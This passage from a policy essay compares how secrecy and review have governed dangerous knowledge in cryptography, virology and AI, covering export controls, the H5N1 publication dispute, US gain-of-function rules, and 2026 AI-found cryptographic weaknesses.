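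How long a lead lasts probably depends mostly on how many outsiders are working on the same problem. In 1974 there were almost none, yet a small group at MIT caught up with GCHQ in four years.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

Personal computers then made ciphers easy to copy. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away a program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") that encrypted email with public-key methods. Friends posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies that the US government could not recall. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

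The export rules also treated paper differently from disks. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers, could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

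The Clinton administration tried to spread strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Because the cipher was secret, the government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no weakness. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The flaw was in the access mechanism, the part the administration most needed to work, and the five experts had concentrated on the cipher.

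Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held when they could buy a different one.

### Two lawsuits and a retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish a cipher he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The rules let officials refuse a licence largely at their own discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. They were also broader than Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive*, which had stopped a single article, because they covered everyone's encryption source code, however harmless.

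Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000, an appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back to a lower court.

Neither ruling settled the matter. The court in Bernstein's case had withdrawn its decision in order to rehear it with more judges, and the government changed the rules before they could. (Lawyers still disagree about whether the reasoning would extend to model weights.)

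The government had been loosening export controls since 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail products of any strength after a technical review, and let people post source code publicly if they notified the government.

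Lawsuits were only part of the reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The controls were costing American companies sales and keeping strong encryption from almost nobody who was determined to get it.

The controls still had an effect. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s the international versions of American browsers came with weak encryption. An intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic could count that as a success. The rules probably failed against criminals and governments that made some effort to get strong encryption, but worked against everyone else.

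### The later cost of export-grade ciphers

The weak versions were known as "export-grade". Their ordinary keys had 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number, so even a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities. The rules also limited the public keys used to set up a connection, typically to 512 bits (the lengths of the two kinds of key aren't comparable). In 1995 the French student Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days with about 120 workstations.

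After 2000 nobody needed export-grade ciphers, but many servers still accepted them so that old software would work. In 2015 *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the Logjam study by David Adrian and colleagues, found that an attacker could exploit one type of 512-bit export key to compromise connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that used encryption. The attack took a week of computing beforehand and then about a minute per connection. The people at risk included Americans, whom the export rules had never been meant to leave with weak encryption. Browser makers responded by refusing short keys.

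Logjam's most alarming figures concern 1,024-bit keys, which were not export-grade, so it would be unfair to blame export rules for them. The paper estimated that a national government could afford to break the most common set of numbers behind these keys, and could then passively read traffic to 18 per cent of popular encrypted websites. Breaking a second set would expose 66 per cent of one common kind of virtual private network. But the 7 per cent of sites exposed through export-grade keys were a direct result of the controls, fifteen years after the government dropped them.

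### AI findings in late 2026

Most encrypted traffic has relied on two types of public-key cryptography, RSA and the newer elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so in 2024 NIST published its first "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations had expected to spend years switching. In the autumn of 2026 AI companies disclosed one set of findings about the mathematics behind the new standards and another about the mathematics behind the older systems, and handled the two very differently.

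Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November, two weeks after sharing them with outside cryptographers. The most prominent result is a new quantum attack on some problems with structured lattices, the type that NIST's standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of those cryptographers, concludes that against the current standards the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The attack matters because larger keys of this type would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The group expects the attack to improve, but advises continuing the switch to these standards because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort.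 It also recommends combining ciphers that rest on different mathematics. The old practice of publishing attacks and assessing them in public therefore still works when an AI model finds the attack.

Two days later the NSA and two other federal offices disclosed that the other set existed. They said in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies urged organisations in general to do the same (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the discovery was new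 and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

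By then the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, states that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. It is unclear whether these rules would be binding. If they were, mathematics that a private company discovered on its own computers would be treated rather like nuclear Restricted Data.

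### Withholding a method and stopping the research

The case for withholding the methods is strong. When a program has a flaw, its maker can usually send out a fix, which is why people who find software flaws often set a deadline and then publish. But a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher affects every product that uses it, and all of them need a new cipher. The NSA points out that some devices have ciphers built into hardware or startup software that their owners may never be able to update. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and a new cipher doesn't protect messages they have already copied, so a published method could do harm even after the switch.

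Defenders lose less than usual from the secrecy because the replacement standards already exist, and an organisation can adopt them without knowing how anyone would attack the old ones. In this respect, defenders are better off in 2026 than in 1974, when IBM and the NSA secretly protected DES and left other designers to make avoidable mistakes.

Withholding the details also does harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic, and that a rushed upgrade will cost more and could knock important systems offline. Organisations can't easily decide what to replace first if they don't know what is weak. The secret is also leaking. Soghoian notes that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may concern a common family of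 elliptic curves. Georgy Flyorov had worked out the existence of the American bomb project in a similar way. Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers often use for weaknesses nobody can yet exploit.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that open inquiry and repeated attack made modern cryptography strong. It adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument approvingly in their joint statement,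 although both had reportedly paused such research.

The history mostly supports Goldwasser. GCHQ's leads lasted two to six years, when very few outsiders were looking. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. A source in the Geo News report said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

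One reasonable argument for a short pause is that nobody can steal work a laboratory hasn't done. If the companies' security can't keep out a foreign intelligence service, each new result may help the people it was meant to protect against. Better security would address that worry without stopping the research, but it takes time to put in place.

A long pause would be much harder to defend, because the same research also tests the replacements. Governments and companies are hurrying to adopt lattice standards, and CIRG regards it as an open question whether improved attacks will make those standards easier to break. If the pause also covers this testing, the organisations best equipped to answer the question will stop studying it while everyone else adopts the standards.

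## Virology: review by funders, boards and journals

Inspectors keep track of plutonium by counting the stock, but counting stocks of a dangerous virus reveals little, because a virus copies itself and a skilled laboratory can sometimes rebuild one from its genetic sequence. Biology also has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Since 1985, a US presidential directive has held that the results of federally funded basic research should circulate freely unless the government classifies them, and it seldom classifies biology. Governments have instead relied on reviewing experiments at several points between proposal and publication.

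### Who can stop an experiment

| Point of review | Who decides | What they can do | What they have in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The agency, charity or company that pays | Refuse money or attach conditions | A plan |
| Laboratory approval | The institution's biosafety committee, plus government inspectors for the most dangerous pathogens | Demand safer conditions or forbid the work | A plan and a laboratory |
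| Publication | The journal's editors, sometimes with outside advice | Ask for cuts or reject the paper | Finished results |
| Export licence | National export-control officials | Forbid sending listed pathogens, or technical information about them, abroad | Finished results or samples |

Funders usually have the most influence, because few laboratories can pay for this work themselves, but one funder can still support work that another has refused. Journal editors are similarly limited, because authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal or post it online.

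Biosafety committees mostly ask whether the work could infect staff or escape, and seldom consider what a stranger could do with the published result. In the United States they exist because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, requires them as a condition of its grants. The present rules cover work with genetically modified material. A draft replacement would also cover toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published in August. The public could comment until 19 October.

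### Asilomar, mousepox and the 1918 virus

The committees began with scientists pausing their own work. In 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the products might be. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead under precautions matched to the risk, and NIH issued guidelines on that basis in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which announces the draft replacement, credits those guidelines with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research.

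The 1974 pause held, probably because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those depended on public grants. But the organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, and the meeting produced rules about accidents but none about publication.

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse plagues with a contraceptive virus reported in the *Journal of Virology* that their modified mousepox virus killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers thought the journal should not have printed the paper. The result was an accident, so a funder reading the original proposal would have had little reason to object.

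In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. An expert committee of the US National Academies then proposed a standing board to advise on dual-use biology research, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board advises the government on the oversight of this research (NSABB, 2012) but can't order anyone to follow its advice.

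In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million people. Health officials asked the board to review the paper shortly before *Science* published it, and the members unanimously supported publication. By then the journal had accepted the paper and the virus existed, so a vote against publication would have withheld only the description of the work.

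### Two papers on bird flu

The board's hardest case came in the autumn of 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it since 2003, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to find out whether it could evolve to spread easily. Each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

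The US government asked NSABB whether the journals should print them. On 20 December the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board gave the same advice on both papers even though Kawaoka's virus was not highly lethal, and the board's acting chairman had to explain why in *Nature*, according to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*.

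The board had never before asked for details to be withheld, and *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, called the recommendation unprecedented. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Albert Osterhaus, a member of the Rotterdam group, said the authors had "grudgingly agreed" to revise their paper despite disagreeing with the advice. The government promised a system to give the missing details to people "with a legitimate need", according to a statement collected in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012).

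Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, objected to the idea of a list. He argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take an interest in a problem and bring a fresh view to it (Zimmer, 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). No committee would put such people on its list, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that a US-run system for deciding which Indonesian scientists could read about a bird flu virus would reopen a dispute over flu samples. Countries had agreed that year to share samples in return for a share of the vaccines and other benefits. Indonesia had stopped sharing H5N1 samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford.

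On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, Fouchier and Kawaoka among them, announced that they would stop this type of H5N1 research for 60 days while governments and the public discussed it. The pause lasted a year, but it covered only new experiments and left open whether to publish the two finished papers. In February, WHO brought together 22 people in Geneva, most of them flu specialists, and the group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

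NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to look at revised manuscripts. This time its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

NIH's account of the meeting, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), gives several reasons. The authors had clarified their results, flu specialists had offered further views, and the members had seen unpublished data on the spread of the virus as well as security information. One clarification was that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, although early news reports had suggested otherwise. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board still wanted some of what Fouchier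 had told the members in person to stay out of the paper.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

The new information was only part of the reason for the reversal. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), by the March meeting the members could no longer choose the option they had backed in the autumn, and had to choose between full publication and none.

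Nobody had managed to build the promised system for sharing the details. If the government had held the full papers, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials might not have had grounds to refuse. Export law was another obstacle. American rules exempt basic research that scientists publish openly, so the deleted parts could have lost the exemption, and sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt might then have needed a licence. Many of the people who most needed the details worked in such countries, because the virus was circulating there.

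Someone would also have had to decide who qualified. Hundreds of laboratories track or study influenza, and each one added to the list would have made a leak more likely. Gregory Breit's committee sent sensitive uranium papers to selected physicists in 1940, but those physicists worked in one country, and most would soon join the same project.

The March vote is weak evidence that the details were harmless, because six members opposed printing Fouchier's paper even when the only alternative was to suppress it, and some of the twelve who voted to publish might have preferred redaction if it had been available. The NSABB evidently still thought redaction worth pursuing, because it went on to prepare the *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*.

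The dispute also showed the weakness of reviewing work only after it is finished. By the time the board saw the papers, Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference, editors and peer reviewers had read the drafts, and two laboratories had the viruses in storage. The board could do nothing about a possible laboratory accident, which many critics feared more than terrorism. Late review is also hard on scientists, who have already spent years on the work and need the publication. NIH had paid for both projects and could have asked whether they should go ahead at the start, when stopping them would have been much easier.

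### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government used the last review point in the table. European Union export rules cover a list of dangerous pathogens and the technology for producing them, but exempt basic scientific research and information already public. Dutch officials told Fouchier that his paper fell under the rules, so he would need a licence to send the revised version to *Science* in Washington. He first said he would send it without one, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April 2012, a few weeks after NSABB's second vote.

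Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Ron Fouchier hadn't needed an export licence to publish his H5N1 research. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem ruled against the centre because the research had a practical aim and so wasn't exempt as basic research. An appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside in 2015 because the centre already had its licence and no longer had a stake in the outcome. It did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

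Like Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his cipher, the case ended without a final ruling on export licences for publication. Fouchier's licence was an odd kind of control because if officials had refused it, he could have published the same paper in a Dutch journal, and the exemption for public information would then have applied to it everywhere.

### Whether the experiments are worth the risk

Both sides call this work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. Defenders of the work argue that viruses evolve whether or not anyone studies them. They say that if scientists know which changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, health agencies can look for those changes in farm samples and start on a vaccine sooner. Critics reply that poultry surveillance is too patchy for agencies to use this knowledge well, that vaccine makers don't need an enhanced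 virus, and that safer experiments answer most of the same questions.

The two sides differ most over the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University used American records for high-containment laboratories to roughly estimate a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory per year that someone would catch the pathogen under study. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, if the virus spread easily between people, at 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Since a flu pandemic can kill millions, even the low figure implies thousands of expected deaths per laboratory per year.

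Fouchier answered with a calculation for his own laboratory, which has more safeguards than most, and estimated less than one pandemic in a billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000. His figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that each one multiplies the protection given by the others. Real accidents often defeat several at once, as when a worker wrongly believes that a sample is dead. Lipsitch and Inglesby took their infection rate from laboratories working on many pathogens, so it may be too high for the best laboratories, but it is based on infections that happened. A funder who gives even modest weight to their estimate would need a large and specific benefit to justify the riskiest experiments.

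In 2014, accidents at US government laboratories drew the White House into the argument. Workers at one laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff at another site found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the government stopped funding new studies that would give influenza, SARS and MERS viruses new functions, as The Scientist reported, and asked researchers with existing grants for such work to pause it.

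### The 2017 framework and the horsepox paper

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing experiments that could create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH and other parts of the department had to refer proposals for such experiments to a departmental committee before funding them. This moved the decision to the start of an experiment, which seemed the right time for it after the H5N1 dispute.

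By 2020 the committee was publicly known to have reviewed only two projects, the continuation of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work, and it had reviewed them in private. Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that NIH was not flagging projects for review. NIH was deciding which of its own grants deserved extra scrutiny, and it had already judged them worth funding.

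The framework also covered only work the department paid for. In January 2018, a month after it came into force, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a group at the University of Alberta that had made the horsepox virus from commercially supplied DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which the world eradicated in 1980 and now officially exists in only two laboratories. Critics said the paper showed others how to bring smallpox back. The researchers wanted a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that the result surprised nobody who knew the field.

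Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a private company, had funded the horsepox work at a Canadian laboratory, so no American funder had authority over it. Two other journals had rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* sent it to its dual-use research committee, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### From review to a ban on funding

In May 2024 the White House replaced the 2017 framework and the older dual-use rules with a single policy. Researchers would assess their own proposals, their institutions would check the assessment, and the riskiest projects would go to the department funding them. Work on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would tell the public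 little about the risky projects it approved.

NIH planned to apply the new policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH began in June to end its support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and to suspend such work everywhere else. The order had called for permanent rules within months, but by September the deadlines had passed without any. Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

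NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis and some studied antibodies, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The suspensions seem to have included a good deal of research that had little to do with the fears behind the order.

The permanent rules came in July 2026, about ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers projects that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, infect new species or resist treatment. Both H5N1 projects would almost certainly be ineligible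 for federal money today. The 1918 flu project probably would be too, because reconstructing an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes.

Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a single government-wide board reviews the project to make sure it doesn't, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said fell outside the definition. This addresses the main fault of the 2017 framework, which let the funder choose what to refer. A researcher or institution can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false statement.

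Most of the difficulty lies in the second half of the definition, the clause about consequences. Microbiologists change the range of hosts a microbe can infect, or select for drug resistance, in many ordinary experiments, and only that clause separates those from the dangerous ones. An official who reads it broadly could ban much of microbiology, since the policy counts trade losses from a damaged crop as a possible consequence, while a narrow reading would ban almost nothing. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, as saying the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM, the American microbiologists' society, objected that stopping these types of research would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead,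 according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The new policy replaces the 2024 policy and, with it, the 2017 framework and the dual-use rules of 2012 and 2014, so none of these is in force in late 2026. The 2025 executive order still applies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH has issued its own guidance and the review board exists. The policy set deadlines of October for the board and mid-November for the guidance, and gives universities until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

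The policy leaves the later review points largely unchanged. It says journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, and it does not change export rules. Wholly private work also remains outside it. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report any such research it does with other funds, but one that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules, so a project like the horsepox one could still go ahead. The policy states that a complete ban would need a new law.

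### Releasing sensitive data in tiers

The policy also exempts purely computational research, including the development of AI models. Developers and outside testers assess the biological risks of those models separately. One computational project has come closest to making the arrangement NSABB wanted in 2011 work.

Companies that make DNA to order generally compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which is one of the few barriers to turning a published sequence into a working copy. AI tools for designing proteins can weaken this check by proposing versions of a toxin that have different sequences but might still work. In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations. They used such tools to redesign dozens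 of harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers privately, and most updated their products before the paper came out. The updated software caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work.

The paper reports its findings in full but omits the redesigned sequences and some of the code. A separate organisation in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the withheld material and releases it in tiers. IBBIS checks who applicants are, where they work and what they want the material for. Those who qualify for the more hazardous tiers sign agreements that limit how they may use it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running. The arrangement also allows for the data to be opened up if they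 stop being dangerous and for a successor to take over if IBBIS closes.

This avoids most of what went wrong in 2012. IBBIS is not a US government agency, so nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get the files from it. The authors had the arrangement ready when the paper appeared, so the editors never had to choose between printing everything and nothing. Few people need the sequences, mainly the makers of screening software and researchers who test it, whereas in 2012 any laboratory that tracked flu might have found the details useful.

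Racaniello's objection still partly applies, because a newcomer with a good idea but no institution will find it harder to get the data. The protection is also limited, because many protein-design tools are free to download and a skilled person who has read the paper could probably generate similar sequences without asking IBBIS. The tiers save defenders that work while denying everyone else a ready-made collection. Even that protection depends on IBBIS screening applicants rigorously, and it had little experience of doing so when the paper appeared.

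Anyone can still avoid the improved screening by ordering from a company that doesn't screen. A new US policy requires screening only in federally funded science. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats and helped found IBBIS, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that only Congress can extend the requirement to other buyers. NTI adds that the text of a suitable law already exists.

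## What the three histories show about which controls hold

Controls on plutonium have lasted about eighty years, while the US advice to cut details from two bird flu papers lasted a little over three months. Politics and luck account for some of the difference, but much of it comes from features of the fields, some of which AI models share.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends mostly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a fix that is easy to distribute. The table compares the three fields on similar questions, and adds the physical inputs and the timing of the controls.

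| | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input to guard | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None | Weak: virus samples and made-to-order DNA |
| Groups able to make the discovery | A handful of laboratories in 1939 | Almost none outside government in 1974, many by the 1990s | Few, for the riskiest experiments |
| Time until another group made it | Weeks to months | 2 to 16 years | Two groups in the same year |
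| Do defenders need the same knowledge? | Hardly at all, for weapon design | Yes | Some do, but experts disagree about how many |
| Can anyone repair the harm? | No | Partly: new ciphers, but not for messages already copied | Partly: vaccines, but slowly |
| Stage of control | Publication, then the moment of discovery, plus materials | Publication, patents and exports | Funding, laboratory, publication and exports |

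The nuclear lead times are short, even though that field had the most secrecy, because they refer to ideas, such as the release of neutrons and the route to plutonium, rather than to finished bombs. Cryptographic ideas stayed secret longer because hardly anyone outside government was looking for them.

Defenders gain little from weapon designs, because knowing how a bomb works doesn't help a city survive one. But power engineers and doctors needed reactor physics, and the United States released much of it in 1955.

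In *Concluding Observations*, Harris compares nuclear, biological and information technology and finds nuclear the easiest to govern and information technology the hardest. Around 2015, Harris counted 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, while export controls on biology covered more than 125 pathogens and toxins.

### Materials and ideas

The gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, is the best evidence against guarding materials and giving up on controlling ideas, even though controls on nuclear material lasted while nuclear secrets leaked. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that improvements in technology and manufacturing have probably already put enrichment within reach of developing countries. He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest resources, according to Nextgov (2014).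 Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded, according to MIT News, that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes.

If Kemp is right, supply controls can't be the main reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk offers a simpler explanation, that most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb. That is probably a large part of the reason for governments, but it applies less to terrorists, who haven't built a bomb either. For them, a lack of material is a more convincing explanation.

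Ideas can also stay secret for a long time. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years, longer than many countries needed to build a centrifuge. Controls seem to last longer when they take more work to get around, and getting hold of a material usually takes more work than rediscovering an idea.

Practical skill, which is neither a material nor an idea, is another obstacle. Libya bought centrifuge drawings and parts but never got a plant working. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe such unwritten laboratory skill as one of the main historical safeguards against misuse. They warn that AI agents connected to automated laboratories could let untrusted people work without that skill.

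### What defenders need

American encryption controls and the plan to redact the flu papers both ran into difficulty because too many people had a legitimate use for the knowledge. No list of trusted recipients could have included them all and stayed secure.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 don't fit this pattern. Many organisations have to defend themselves, but they can do so by switching ciphers, without knowing the withheld methods. The number of defenders therefore matters less than whether they need the dangerous details or only the remedy.

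Software flaws are usually easy to protect against because users can install a fix without reading about the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which was expensive, so the paper probably helped burglars more than a typical software disclosure helps hackers. They conclude that openness is likely to improve security less in AI than in software, since many misuses of AI have no fix comparable to a software update.

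### The timing of review

Gregory Breit's committee succeeded in 1940 by reviewing fission papers at the publication stage. NSABB reviewed the flu papers at the same stage, but that seems to have been too late. One difference is that the danger from fission research came mainly from people reading the papers, while the flu viruses could have escaped from the laboratory even if nobody published anything.

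Earlier review can also fail. It would probably have missed the mousepox result, and funders referred very few projects to the 2017 review committee.

Releasing a trained model is more like publishing a fission paper than a flu paper. Much of the harm people worry about would follow from release, and a developer can test the finished model before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewing a finished model before release could therefore work better than late review did for viruses. It can't be the only control, because it doesn't prevent theft or accidents during testing.

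### Where model weights fit

A model's weight file is as easy to copy as a text, but the first copy is very expensive to make. Like weights, the email encryption program PGP was easy to copy and worked as soon as someone ran it, but one programmer could write it. Weights are therefore much easier to guard than PGP was until the developer publishes them, and about as hard to guard afterwards.

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), nuclear history has no good equivalent of publishing weights. The paper points out that a country with a bomb design still has to make the plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone with published weights and moderate skill can skip the expensive training, and the weights are not used up the way nuclear material is.

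How far that comparison holds depends on the harm. A model that writes working attack code gives an attacker nearly everything they need apart from computing power and a target, whereas someone who learns from a model how to alter a virus still has months of laboratory work to do. So in biology, model weights remain closer to a very good textbook with a patient tutor, at least until automated laboratories do more of the work.

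Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps attackers who have the skill to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. This group is unusually large for frontier weights because training a model costs far more than running it. The strongest attackers, such as major intelligence services, may gain relatively little.

The results for AI on the other rows of the table are mixed. Many groups can build capable models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built only two. Rivals now tend to catch up within months, which suggests that leads are short. Defenders need the same capability as attackers for finding software flaws, and they can repair much of the damage when those flaws are exploited. They have less need for a model that designs pathogens, and the harm from a pandemic can't be reversed.

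### Computing power as the guarded input

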